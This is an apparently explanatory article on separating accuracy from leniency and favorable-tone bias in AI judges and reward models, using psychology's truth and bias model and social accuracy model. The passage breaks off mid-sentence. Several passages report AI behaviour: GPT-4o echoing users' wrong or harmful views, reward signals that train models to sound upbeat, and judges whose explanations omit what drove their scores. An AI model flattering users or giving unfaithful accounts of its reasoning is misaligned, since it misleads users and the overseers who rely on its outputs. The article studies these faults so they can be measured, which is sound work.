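# Separating accuracy from favorable-tone bias in the scores of AI judges and reward models

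## What AI judges and reward models do, and what one agreement score hides

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score a piece of output or to choose the better of two. A reward model is a language model trained on preferences to give any response a single number. Both usually grade the output of other models, in place of human graders, who are slow and expensive. Any grader, human or AI, may give a high score because the output is right or only because it sounds good. Psychologists who study how people judge one another have worked on this problem since the 1950s. Two of their statistical tools, the truth and bias model and the social accuracy model, can estimate the two influences separately.

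### What goes in and what comes out

In the simplest set-up, a judge reads a question and one candidate answer, inserted into a prompt template, and returns a number. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge this way, with scores from 1 to 10. The other common set-up is pairwise, where the judge compares two answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave each judge an instruction, a user's question and two responses. The instruction listed six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, and told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. A language model answers such a prompt with a short explanation that ends in a verdict. Some newer judges, known as typed decision models, return a probability for each option without writing an explanation.

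A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. The score has no natural unit, so a reward of 3.1 means little until it is compared with another response's score on the same prompt, such as 2.4. Developers usually train reward models on people's subjective preferences, which MIT News called the standard approach in a 2024 article on political bias in these models.

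Scores of both kinds are used in evaluation. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong describe a developer who has to decide whether to switch models when a new one comes out every few weeks. Human evaluation does not scale, so one model grades another. If the grader rewards favorable wording, the developer may wrongly switch to the model with more positive prose. This error does not change the models themselves.

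A typical training run samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. If two responses are equally correct but the more upbeat one gets a higher reward for its wording, the model learns to sound upbeat. Over many thousands of prompts, a small preference for tone can become a habit. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that using judgments as training feedback can amplify bias in this way, and Xu and colleagues add that the biases pass unnoticed into the models that the judges should be auditing.

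GPT-4o is probably the best-known public case of an overly agreeable model. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) recounts that OpenAI rolled it back in April 2025 after wide criticism that it echoed users' sentiments even when they were wrong or harmful. This behavior is roughly what one would expect from scores that reward pleasant text, but the episode alone does not show that a reward model was at fault, and echoing a user is not quite the same as sounding favorable.

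*The Silent Judge* (2025) suggests that a judge's explanation does not reliably show what moved its score. Labels attached to responses, such as a recent or an old date, or a human or machine author, shifted verdicts, but none of the written justifications mentioned them. Using stronger models only partly solves the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested prompted judges and reward models side by side and found strong examples of both still highly susceptible to several biases. Judges have since improved in some respects, and the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Tone can still reduce accuracy, at least in typed decision models, since an emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. In that test the emotion counted against the better answer,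 so tone need not always raise a score.

### Same average error, different judges

People who rely on a judge usually check it against human labels or known answers and report one figure, such as the percentage of agreement or the average error. Very different judges can get the same figure.

Two judges can have the same average error but differ in how well they rank outputs. Suppose four outputs have true scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Judge A scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10, while judge B gives each one a 5. A is off by 2 each time and B is off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so both have an average absolute error of 2. But A is uniformly lenient, so it preserves the order of the outputs and the gaps between them, while B's scores don't track the true scores at all. A's scores can therefore be used to pick the best output, and B's can't. With a pass mark of 7, A wrongly passes the output that deserves a 6, and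 B fails all four, including the one that deserves an 8.

Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, made the general objection to such discrepancy scores seventy years ago. Researchers at the time measured "empathy" by asking one person to predict another's questionnaire answers and adding up the misses. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report whose argument psychologists usually cite from his 1955 article of nearly the same title, showed with plain algebra that the squared misses are a sum of four separate parts:

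- *elevation*: whether the judge's ratings sit at the right overall level;
- *differential elevation*: whether the judge can tell which people stand higher overall;
- *stereotype accuracy*: whether the judge knows which questionnaire items run high for everybody;
- *differential accuracy*: whether the judge can tell where one particular person departs from that general pattern.

With a single score per output, only the overall level and the tracking of differences remain. Write $x$ for the truth and $y$ for the judge's score, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their averages, $s_x$ and $s_y$ for their standard deviations, and $r$ for the correlation between them. Then

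$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar{y}-\bar{x})^2 + \left(s_y^2 + s_x^2 - 2\,r\,s_x s_y\right).$$

The first term is the error in level, and the bracket is the error in tracking. Judge A's squared error of 4 is all from level, while Judge B's squared error of 5 is all from tracking.

Cronbach pointed out that, as a result, a judge who makes bold distinctions with a modest correlation of 0.40 can come out worse than a judge with no insight who makes no distinctions. For example, a third judge, Judge C, scores the same four outputs 2, 8, 4 and 6, which gives exactly that correlation.

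| Judge | Scores for true values 2, 4, 6, 8 | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Slope on truth | Average score minus average truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 | +2 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 8, 4, 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 |

C's scores carry some information and B's carry none, yet B ties with C on absolute error and beats it on squared error. C could also reduce its squared error without its scores becoming more informative. Pulling them toward the middle, to 3.8, 6.2, 4.6 and 5.4, lowers the squared error from 6 to 4.2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. So a developer who picks the judge with the lowest error may be picking the one whose scores stay closest to the middle.

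Replacing the average error with a correlation does not solve the problem, because it gives Judge A a perfect 1 and hides its leniency. Cronbach was fairly relaxed about that. He thought the overall level mostly reflected how a person reads the words on the scale, and advised researchers to measure it separately or remove it. That advice works for ranking, but not for a judge that applies a pass mark. Tessa West and David Kenny repeated the objection to discrepancy scores in 2011, when they proposed the truth and bias model, which estimates level and tracking separately.

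AI judges that agree with human graders about equally often can still differ widely in how readily they approve answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) treats each judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answering "correct" with a second probability, its leniency. Llama2-70B, Mistral-7B and JudgeLM-7B had nearly the same chance-corrected agreement with human graders (0.69, 0.66 and 0.65), but their estimated leniency was 0.99, 0.87 and 0.19. By these estimates, when the judges were not following the truth, Llama2-70B approved almost every answer, while JudgeLM-7B rejected about four in five. These models are old, but similar agreement scores can hide the same difference in newer judges.

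Ahmed and colleagues found a similar imbalance when 14 language models judged feedback on 366 buggy programs by high-school students. The judges recognized more than 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. If 90% of the outputs in a test set were correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with the truth 89% of the time, slightly less than the 90% it would get by approving everything.

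### Slopes, intercepts and multilevel models

Regression replaces the single figure with several by fitting the straight line that best predicts the judge's scores from the true scores. The *slope* is how many points the predicted score rises when the true score rises by one point. It is 1 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. The *intercept* is the predicted score when the true score is zero. Zero may lie off the scale, so analysts often subtract the average true score from every true score first. The intercept is then the predicted score for an output with an average true score. For Judge A, it is 7 when the average true score is 5, which is the same two points of leniency.

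A regression with truth as its only predictor can still mislead. Suppose the four outputs also differ in tone, and a rater who measures only how favorable they sound gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8, matching their true values. A judge that responds only to tone could then give the same scores, with zero error and a slope on truth of 1. Psychologists call this indirect accuracy, because the judge gets the right answer by following a cue that happens to correlate with it. Detecting the problem requires outputs whose tone and truth are not perfectly correlated, and a regression with two slopes, one for truth with tone held fixed and one for tone with truth held fixed. West and Kenny call the influences that these slopes measure the truth force and the bias force. For an AI judge, the bias here is valence, meaning how favorable a text sounds, so *valence force* is a clearer name.

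Evaluations rarely consist of one judge and four outputs. If five judges each score 100 outputs, the 500 scores are not independent, because scores from the same judge resemble one another, and so do scores of the same output. A *multilevel model* is a regression that accounts for this by letting intercepts and slopes differ between judges, and between outputs where the data permit. It estimates both the average slope and how much slopes vary. A judge with few scores gets an estimate closer to the average, which keeps a few odd scores from looking like a strong bias.

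### Three things that go by the name of positive bias

Leniency is the simplest of them. A lenient judge scores every output too high by the same amount, regardless of tone. *Glossary* (Kenny, 2024) calls the gap between average perception and average truth "constant bias", and Judge A's two extra points are entirely this kind of bias. An equal shift cancels out when you compare scores from the same judge, so it doesn't affect that judge's rankings or training that only compares responses to the same prompt. It matters when someone sets a threshold or compares scores from different judges.

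A preference for favorable-sounding text is a different fault, because it raises some outputs' scores relative to others. *BiasScope* (2026) classifies it as sentiment bias, a systematic preference for positive or negative sentiment. Xu and colleagues give a usable test, which is to rewrite an answer so that its surface changes but its facts and logic stay the same. An unbiased judge's expected score should not change. A preference for favorable tone cancels out in a comparison only if the two outputs sound equally favorable, so it is the more worrying fault for training.

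In the last sense, positivity bias means rating desirable traits high and undesirable traits low, more or less regardless of the answer, so it only appears when a judge rates several criteria. Asked how clear, polite and evasive an answer is, a judge with this bias gives high marks for clarity and politeness and a low mark for evasiveness. A judge that favors the top of the scale would mark evasiveness high as well, so one negatively worded criterion is enough to distinguish the two biases. Part of the pattern may also be correct, since most answers probably are clearer than they are evasive. The social accuracy model therefore separates normative accuracy, which is how closely ratings follow the true profile of the average target, from distinctive accuracy, which is how closely they follow the ways in which one target differs from that average.

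The term "positivity" can be confusing here because Kenny uses it for a perceiver's tendency to evaluate all targets favorably or all unfavorably, which is closer to leniency than to a preference for desirable traits. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) provides the closest AI evidence for the desirable-traits meaning. When language models were asked for their impressions of the users who wrote the prompts, their answers leaned so strongly positive that the researchers judged them unreliable and examined the models' internal states instead. Whether models lean the same way when grading another model's work is a separate question.

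### Whether anyone has applied the psychology models to AI

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted either the truth and bias model or the social accuracy model to AI judges or reward models. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* uses the similar term "truth-bias" for something different, a readiness to believe that statements are true.

The closest related work is *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether models favor their own writing. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three human raters scored each of the 5,364 answers, and the same nine models then judged them. The regression predicts a judge's score from the average human score. Each judge has its own slope and leniency term, plus a bonus for its own answers and another for answers from models of the same family. In the paper's illustration, with a slope of 0.8 and a bonus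 of 0.25, an answer of quality 0.5 gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. On the real data, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high.

That is already much of the truth and bias model, with human scores as the truth, but it lacks a term for tone. If better answers tend to be worded more favorably, a judge's bias toward favorable wording will inflate the slope. If a model writes in the tone it rewards as a judge, the same bias will look like self-preference. Adding a measure of each answer's valence would change the model only slightly, but it would require answers that vary in tone independently of quality. Xu and colleagues have built roughly this kind of material, with favorable and unfavorable versions of the same answer. Applying the two psychology models to AI judges is therefore a proposal, but researchers have already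 tested its parts separately.

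## The truth and bias model: three numbers from one regression

West and Kenny's 2011 article, *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment*, presents a model for any judgment that a researcher can compare with a measured truth, such as a student's guess about a roommate's feelings or a mother's estimate of how much her child cheats. They treat a judgment as pulled toward both the truth and something else. A single regression estimates the strength of each pull and the judge's overall tendency to go too high or too low.

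### Forces, values and moderators

Each attraction has a *value*, the point on the scale toward which it pulls the judgment, and a *force*, the strength of that pull. Suppose Ann rates her roommate's happiness from 1 to 7. The truth has a value of 3, which is what the roommate reports, and Ann's own happiness has a value of 6. If Ann answers 5, her own happiness may have influenced her more than the truth did, or she may answer 5 for everybody. The forces are slopes, so estimating them takes many judgments in which both values vary.

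Ann's mood is a *bias variable*, West and Kenny's term for anything other than the truth that attracts judgments. In research on couples and roommates, the bias variable is usually the judge's own standing on whatever he or she is judging. Psychologists call its influence assumed similarity, or projection. A *moderator* changes the size of the forces or of the overall bias without attracting judgments to any particular point. For example, tiredness might make Ann pay less attention to her roommate, which would weaken the truth force.

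The same distinctions apply to AI judges. If a developer releases a new model that writes more cheerfully, its outputs have a higher valence, and a judge that favors cheerful text will give them higher scores even though the judge's valence force hasn't changed. If the developer instead rewrites the judging prompt so that the judge gives less weight to tone, the valence force changes. The developer can't distinguish these two cases from average scores alone.

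### The basic equation

The equation has one term for each influence:

$$J = b_0 + tT + bB + E.$$

$J$ is the judgment, $T$ the truth and $B$ the bias variable. Before fitting the equation, the analyst subtracts the average truth from all three, so that each one is a distance above or below that average. The other terms are:

- $b_0$, the directional bias: how far the judgment lies above or below the average truth when both $T$ and $B$ are at that average;
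- $t$, the truth force: how much the judgment rises when the truth rises by one unit and the bias variable stays the same;
- $b$, the bias force: how much the judgment rises when the bias variable rises by one unit and the truth stays the same;
- $E$, the error: whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Later papers often call $t$ "tracking accuracy" and $b_0$ "mean-level bias".

The intercept is useful because the judgments are centered on the average truth. If the analyst subtracted each variable's own average instead, the intercept would be zero for every judge, and the lenient Judge A would look the same as an unbiased one. With West and Kenny's centering, Judge A's intercept is 2, which equals its two points of leniency. In a real example from *Half Empty and Half Full?* (Kim, Reis and colleagues, 2023), 56 couples rated how lovingly they and their partners had behaved each day for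 two weeks, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, people rated their own behavior 5.70 and their partner's 5.53. The estimated directional bias was −0.171, almost exactly the gap between the two averages.

West and Kenny illustrated the equation with 65 pairs of roommates. The truth was the roommate's own report, and the bias variable was the judge's report about himself or herself. They estimated

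$$b_0 = -0.042, \qquad t = 0.201, \qquad b = 0.539.$$

The directional bias is close to zero, so the roommates were about right on average. But for two roommates who differed by one point and whose judges had the same score, the predicted judgments differed by only a fifth of a point. A one-point difference between the judges' own scores changed the prediction by more than half a point.

### Indirect accuracy, and why bias is not error

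In this model, a bias is any influence on a judgment other than the truth, not necessarily a mistake as in everyday speech. A bias can even make judgments more accurate. For example, roommates tend to resemble each other, so someone who assumes that a roommate shares their feelings will often be nearly right.

The size of this benefit follows from the equation. Let $a$ be how much the bias variable rises, on average, when the truth rises by one unit:

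$$B = a_0 + aT + u,$$

where $u$ is the part of the bias variable that is uncorrelated with the truth. Putting this into the basic equation gives

$$J = (b_0 + ba_0) + (t + ab)T + (bu + E).$$

A regression that leaves out the bias variable therefore gives a slope of $t + ab$ on the truth, which is the total accuracy. The truth force $t$ is the direct part, and the product $ab$ is the indirect accuracy. For the roommates, $a$ was 0.344, so the indirect accuracy was 0.344 × 0.539 = 0.185 and the total was 0.201 + 0.185 = 0.386. About 48% of the total accuracy came through the bias.

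That 48% depends on both the judges and the roommates. If a housing office paired students at random and they never grew alike, $a$ would be near zero and nearly all the indirect accuracy would disappear, even if the judges' truth and bias forces stayed the same. Likewise, an AI judge that favors upbeat answers would lose its indirect accuracy on a test set where tone is uncorrelated with the truth.

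More bias does not have to mean less accuracy, because $t$ and $b$ are separate slopes. A judge can respond to both the truth and the bias variable, to only one, or to neither. *Accuracy and bias in perceptions of relationship authenticity* (2020) reports two of these combinations. People's judgments of how willing their partner was to increase intimacy were accurate and showed assumed similarity. Their judgments of how much their partner disliked deception showed strong assumed similarity but no evidence of accuracy.

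Directional bias is also separate from tracking, as Judge A's scores showed. In *Are you tired of “us?”*, Dobson, Stanton and colleagues (2023) studied three samples of 80, 136 and 115 couples and found that people tended to overestimate how bored their partners were with the relationship, though only marginally in the smallest sample. They had predicted that people would underestimate it to protect themselves. People also tracked their partners' boredom in all three samples, with truth forces of 0.11, 0.32 and 0.14. So a judge can overestimate boredom overall and still notice who is more bored than whom.

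### Negative accuracy

The truth force can also be negative, meaning that the judgments fall as the truth rises, with the bias variable held fixed. West and Kenny call this negative accuracy. A judge with no accuracy gives scores unrelated to the truth, but one with a truth force of −0.5 has picked up information about it, because reversing its scores would make them useful.

Total accuracy can be negative even when the truth force is positive. Suppose an AI judge has a truth force of 0.1 and a valence force of 0.5, and valence falls by half a point for every point that the truth rises. Valence could follow this pattern in a test set where wrong answers are confident and cheerful, while correct answers are full of caveats. The total accuracy is 0.1 + (−0.5 × 0.5) = −0.15, so on average the judge gives more accurate answers lower scores. The developer would need to reduce the judge's response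 to tone rather than reverse its scores, because the judge does respond to the truth in the right direction, if weakly.

### Adding a moderator

West and Kenny's third equation adds a moderator, $M$, which may change all three numbers:

$$J = b_0 + tT + bB + mM + pTM + qBM + E.$$

When $M$ rises by one unit, directional bias changes by $m$, the truth force by $p$, and the bias force by $q$. If $M$ is 0 in one condition and 1 in another, the truth force is $t$ in the first and $t + p$ in the second.

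In one of their examples, mothers judged their children's cheating, with threat as the moderator. Threat cut the truth force from 1.007, where the mothers' judgments rose almost point for point with the actual cheating, to about 0.02, where they barely followed it. In the equation above, $p$ would be about −0.99. Pooling all the mothers would have given a moderate truth force that described neither condition.

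Researchers still use this form. *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* used it to test whether mindfulness changes how people perceive their partners' emotions in a discussion, with a rating for every 30 seconds. The regression's five predictors are the partner's actual emotion, the perceiver's own emotion, the perceiver's mindfulness, and the product of mindfulness with each emotion.

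The moderator terms can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same average error. *Love Lost in Translation* asked why people who avoid emotional closeness might misjudge a partner's positive emotions. They may pay too little attention, which would lower the truth force, or they may be pessimistic, which would lower the directional bias but leave their tracking intact. Similarly, an AI judge that becomes less accurate under a new prompt may have lost tracking or become more biased. If only $m$ has changed, the developer can correct the scores by adding or subtracting a constant, but this would not restore lost tracking.

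### Letting every judge differ

So far each force has been the same for everyone. With several judgments from each judge, West and Kenny's fourth equation gives every judge his or her own directional bias and forces:

$$J_{ij} = b_{0i} + t_iT_{ij} + b_iB_{ij} + E_{ij}.$$

The subscript $i$ stands for the judge and $j$ for the occasion or the item. This multilevel model also estimates whether the three numbers vary together across judges.

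For roommates who made repeated judgments, West and Kenny estimated an average truth force of 0.050 and an average bias force of 0.515. The bias force is about the same as before, but the truth force is only a quarter of its earlier size. Repeated judgments also let us estimate the correlation between $t_i$ and $b_i$ across people, which shows whether accuracy and bias trade off. A negative correlation would mean that people who follow the truth more closely rely less on themselves. A correlation near zero would mean that a person's bias does little to predict how closely they follow the truth. The equation implies neither result, so the correlation has to be estimated for each new group of judges.

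With repeated judgments, the analyst must also choose which average to subtract. Kim and colleagues centered the ratings on each partner's own average across days, so their truth force measures whether people noticed that a partner was more loving than usual that day, not whether they could tell a loving partner from a cold one. For AI judges, the choice matters when a test set includes answers from several models. If the analyst subtracts each model's own average quality, the truth force measures whether the judge can tell a model's better answers from its worse ones. If the analyst subtracts one average for the whole set, it also reflects whether the judge can tell strong models from weak ones. A judge could be good at telling models apart but poor at telling one model's answers apart, which would make it suitable for leaderboards but much less suitable for training a single model.

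### Comparison with the lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgment in a related way in the 1950s. In his lens model, people never perceive the truth directly and have to infer it from cues, as when someone judges how far away a hill is from its size and haziness. A cue's contribution to accuracy is how strongly it is related to the truth multiplied by how much the judge relies on it, at least when the cues are unrelated to one another. Indirect accuracy is the same kind of product, with the judge's own feelings as the cue. In the roommate data, 0.344 is how strongly those feelings are related to the truth, and 0.539 is how much the judge relies on them.

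The main difference is that West and Kenny's equation also has a direct path from the truth to the judgment, which covers every cue the researcher did not measure. The truth force therefore depends on which cues were measured as well as on the judge's insight. If a researcher could measure every cue and add them all to the regression, the truth force would fall toward zero, even though the judge would be just as accurate.

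AI judges have only the text and what they learned in training to go on. When valence is the only bias variable, the truth force includes both the judge's real checking, such as redoing a calculation or recalling a fact, and any response to length, formatting or citations that happen to go with correct answers. A high truth force therefore shows that the judge follows the truth using something other than tone, but that could still be a superficial feature of the text.

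### The terms for an AI judge

Human judges in these studies often rate people they live with, so they are a rather distant analogy for AI graders. *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* provides a closer one. It used the truth and bias model to compare what outside observers thought about people's conversations with what the participants reported. Like those observers, an AI judge is an outsider that rates many cases.

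With valence as the bias variable, the equation becomes

$$J = b_0 + tT + bV + E.$$

| Term | In the roommate data | For an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | Judgment of the roommate | Score given to an output |
| $T$ | The roommate's own report | Measured correctness or quality of the output |
| $B$ or $V$ | The judge's report about himself or herself | How favorable the output sounds |
| $b_0$ | Overall over- or underestimation | Leniency or severity |
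| $t$ | Tracking of real differences between roommates | Tracking of real differences in quality, at equal valence |
| $b$ | Assumed similarity | Response to tone, at equal quality |
| $M$ | Anything that changes these numbers | Prompt wording, or familiarity with the evaluated model |

In couples research, analysts can subtract the average truth from the scores, the truth and the bias variable. Both partners usually fill in the same questionnaire, so everyone's self-report serves once as the truth and once as the bias variable, and the two averages match. Valence is usually on a different scale. For example, a sentiment tool may return a number between −1 and 1, while the average true score is 6. Subtracting 6 from the valence would make the intercept the predicted score for a text with a valence of 6, which cannot exist. It is better to subtract the average valence from the valence, and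 the average truth from the scores and the truth. The intercept then equals the average score minus the average truth.

Suppose that truth, valence and scores all run from 0 to 10, with an average truth of 6 and an average valence of 5, and that a judge has $b_0 = 0.5$, a truth force of $t = 0.6$ and a valence force of $b = 0.3$. A poor but cheerful answer, with a truth of 4 and a valence of 8, gets a predicted score of 6 + 0.5 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3 = 6.2. A better but flatter answer, with a truth of 6 and a valence of 3, gets 6 + 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.9. The judge scores the worse answer higher, even though the judge's truth force is twice its valence force.

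The ratio $b/t$ is the number of quality points that one extra point of valence offsets, here 0.5. The poor answer was 2 points worse in quality, which 4 extra points of valence would have offset, and it had 5. The half-point leniency made no difference because both answers received it. The ratio depends on the valence scale, so readers can interpret it only if they know what one point of valence looks like. Converting everything to standard deviations might avoid this problem, but Kim and colleagues left standardized effect sizes out of their results because researchers have no widely agreed method of computing them for these models.

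In the roommate data, Ann's mood is her own, so another judge of the same roommate would have a different value on the bias variable, but the valence of an answer is the same for every AI judge. If five AI judges all favor upbeat text, their errors will point in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The closest AI counterpart of assumed similarity would be how closely an answer resembles the one the judge would have written. An analyst could add that resemblance to the equation as another bias variable, alongside valence.

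Valence is a sensible place to start because it clearly affects current judges. Lukassen and colleagues measured how much several manipulations changed the verdicts of five language models from 2026. Changing the sentiment shifted verdicts by 29 to 38 points, compared with 1 to 6 points for changing the position of the answers. These figures are not valence forces, which would also need a direction and a scale for tone. If emotional wording lowers an answer's score, $b$ is negative.

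### Later criticisms and extensions

*Assessing accuracy in close relationships research* (Stern and West, 2018) presented the model to relationship researchers as a flexible way to ask different questions about accuracy. Most of the later difficulties concern how to apply the model, and researchers have at least partly solved several of them.

The judgment is always the outcome in the basic model, so the model describes how people judge but not what their accuracy leads to. Kim and colleagues partly got around this by adding each partner's satisfaction on the following day as a predictor. Its coefficient shows whether satisfaction goes with higher or lower judgments, and the coefficients of its products with the truth and bias variables show whether it goes with a stronger truth or bias force. This works, but it puts the consequence among the predictors.

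Response surface analysis, a more direct method, predicts an outcome from the judgment, the truth, their squares and their product, and then examines the predicted outcome at every combination of judgment and truth. Dobson and colleagues used it after the truth and bias model and found that people reported a worse relationship only when they correctly perceived that their partner was very bored. A single "accuracy effect" would have missed that accuracy went with a worse relationship only when the truth was unpleasant. For AI judges, the outcome could be the quality of a model trained on the scores. A developer could then check whether overrating bad answers harms the model more than underrating good ones by the same amount.

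The version in which every judge differs can also have more terms than the data can estimate. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* started with the structure Stern and West had proposed for the variation between people, but the model failed to converge. The researchers simplified the structure step by step, from twelve terms to eight in one analysis and four in the other. The average results were still clear, with people tracking their partner's feelings but relying much more on their own. AI judges don't come in couples, so they need only six terms, three variances and three correlations. But a test with five judges has only five values of each force from which to estimate them, so it may give a usable estimate of the average valence force while revealing little about how judges vary.

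A more basic objection is that controlling for an imperfectly measured variable removes only part of its influence, as Vanhove (2020) points out in *Baby steps in Bayes*. If human graders measure quality with some error, and better answers also sound more favorable, part of the judge's response to quality will show up as a response to tone. Analysts can adjust for this error if they have an estimate of its size. Kenny calls the adjustment correction for attenuation.

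The bias force also depends on the question. *Truth and bias in daily judgments of support receipt between romantic partners* (2016) followed 80 couples for 35 days and found that people projected less when the behavior was less emotionally significant or the question was more specific. An AI judge's valence force may be larger for a vague criterion such as helpfulness than for a narrow one such as whether a function returns the right value, so an estimate from one criterion may not hold for the others. The estimates also depend on which outputs the researcher selects and on the units of each scale, and yes-or-no verdicts need a different form of the equation.

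## The social accuracy model: accuracy across several criteria

Many developers give their AI judge a rubric that asks for a separate score on each of several criteria, such as correctness, clarity and politeness. The truth and bias model would need a separate regression for each criterion. The social accuracy model, which the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz introduced in 2010, covers all the criteria in one regression. It was designed for studies in which many people rate many others on a long list of traits. In an AI evaluation, the judge replaces the rater, each response replaces the person rated, and the criteria replace the traits. An analyst can also treat a whole evaluated AI model as what is being rated by averaging its scores over many responses.

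A judge can gain normative accuracy just by knowing what responses are usually like, but distinctive accuracy requires reading the response at hand.

### The equation

Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, write the model out in full. With letters that match the truth and bias model, it is

$$J_{pkc} = \beta_{0pk} + \beta_{1pk}\,\bar{T}_c + \beta_{2pk}\,(T_{kc} - \bar{T}_c) + E_{pkc}.$$

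$J_{pkc}$ is the score that judge $p$ gives response $k$ on criterion $c$. $T_{kc}$ is the response's true score on that criterion, and $\bar{T}_c$ is the average true score on it across all responses. The list of these averages is the *average profile*. The slopes are:

- $\beta_1$, normative accuracy: how much the judge's scores rise from one criterion to another when the average profile rises by one point;
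- $\beta_2$, distinctive accuracy: how much a score rises when the response is one point further above the average on that criterion.

A judge that copied the true scores would have a slope of 1 on both.

Each slope can differ between judges and between responses. For distinctive accuracy,

$$\beta_{2pk} = \beta_2 + u_{2p} + u_{2k} + u_{2pk},$$

where $\beta_2$ is the overall average, $u_{2p}$ belongs to the judge, $u_{2k}$ to the response and $u_{2pk}$ to that particular pairing. Kenny calls these three departures perceiver, target and relational distinctive accuracy. A low $u_{2k}$ marks a response that every judge finds hard to grade, perhaps because its one mistake is buried in a long proof.

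Tissera and colleagues subtracted the overall average rating from the ratings, which is fine for studying profiles but hides leniency that the intercept would otherwise show. For an AI judge, it is better to subtract the overall average truth from both the scores and $\bar{T}_c$, so that the intercept keeps its earlier meaning.

Normative accuracy is essentially what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy. Distinctive accuracy combines his other two tracking components, because a response that is one point better than average on everything departs from the average by 1 on every criterion. *Morally questionable actors' meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive* adapts the model to judgments of people's motives and subtracts each person's average from the truth, leaving only the pattern of high and low traits. Developers usually want to know which response is better overall, so they should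 probably not subtract each response's average.

### How a judge can do well without reading the response

Suppose the average true scores on correctness, completeness, clarity and politeness are 5, 5, 7 and 8. Response 1 has true scores of 2, 6, 7 and 9, so it is thorough and polite but mostly wrong. Response 2 has true scores of 8, 4, 7 and 7, so it is correct but leaves things out. Judge D gives every response the average profile. Judge E gives each response scores halfway between the average profile and the response's true scores.

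| | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Response 1, truth | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Response 1, departure from average | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge D on Response 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge E on Response 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Response 2, truth | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Response 2, departure from average | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Judge D on Response 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
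| Judge E on Response 2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 7.5 |

To correlate Judge D's scores with the truth for Response 1, subtract each list's own mean. Judge D's scores become −1.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 1.75, and the true scores become −4, 0, 1 and 3. The products of the matching numbers add up to 11, and the squares add up to 6.75 and 26, so

$$r = \frac{11}{\sqrt{6.75 \times 26}} = 0.83.$$

Judge D gives the wrong answer and the right answer the same 5 for correctness, even though most people would take its correlation of 0.83 as a sign of a good judge. The problem is visible in the regression, where Judge D has a normative accuracy of 1 and a distinctive accuracy of 0. Judge E, which has a normative accuracy of 1 and a distinctive accuracy of 0.5, gives the wrong answer 3.5 and the right answer 6.5 for correctness. Judge D's correlation also depends heavily on the response, and it drops to 0.32 for Response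 2, which is less typical.

People rely heavily on the average profile when they have little information. Tissera and colleagues had 547 students meet in small groups, talk one-on-one for two or three minutes and rate each other on 24 traits. Measured against the students' self-descriptions, normative accuracy was 0.82 and distinctive accuracy only 0.09. Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025), in *Who Did I Swipe On?*, found the same imbalance when 196 judges rated the personalities behind online dating profiles, with normative and distinctive slopes of 0.44 and 0.04. An AI judge can read the whole response, so its distinctive accuracy should be higher, but a high overall agreement score would not be evidence of that.

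The average profile depends on which responses go into it. Human, Sandstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Accurate First Impressions Leave a Lasting Impression*, studied 113 students but took the average from 380 students in the same population, which made it less sensitive to who took part. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* removed the average by standardizing each trait separately for younger men, older men, younger women and older women. AI evaluations often need a separate average profile for each type of task. If a test set mixes code with poems and uses a single average profile, a judge whose scores reflect only what code and poems are usually like will appear to have distinctive accuracy.

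### Two versions of normative accuracy

Papers that use the model do not all enter the truth in the same way, and this changes what the normative coefficient means. *Morally questionable actors’ meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive* puts the truth into the regression without subtracting the average profile. Leaving out the subscripts on the slopes, the equation above can be rearranged to show the effect:

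$$J_{pkc} = \beta_0 + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,\bar{T}_c + \beta_2\,T_{kc} + E_{pkc}.$$

Distinctive accuracy is the same in both versions, but the coefficient on the average profile becomes $\beta_1 - \beta_2$, which measures how much the judge relies on the average beyond what the response justifies. A perfect judge gets 1 in Tissera and colleagues' version and 0 in this one. In one of the studies of motives, 256 observers had coefficients of 0.19 on the truth and 0.45 on the average profile, so normative accuracy in Tissera and colleagues' version would be about 0.64, the sum of the two. Kenny's glossary defines normative accuracy with the truth held fixed, which matches the rearranged version. Normative accuracy can be compared across papers, or across AI judges that different teams evaluated, only if they used the same version.

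### Adding positivity bias

To estimate positivity bias as well, the analyst needs a measure of how desirable each criterion is. Tissera and colleagues got theirs by asking 30 other people to rate each trait's social desirability from 1 to 7. With $S_c$ for the desirability of criterion $c$, the equation becomes

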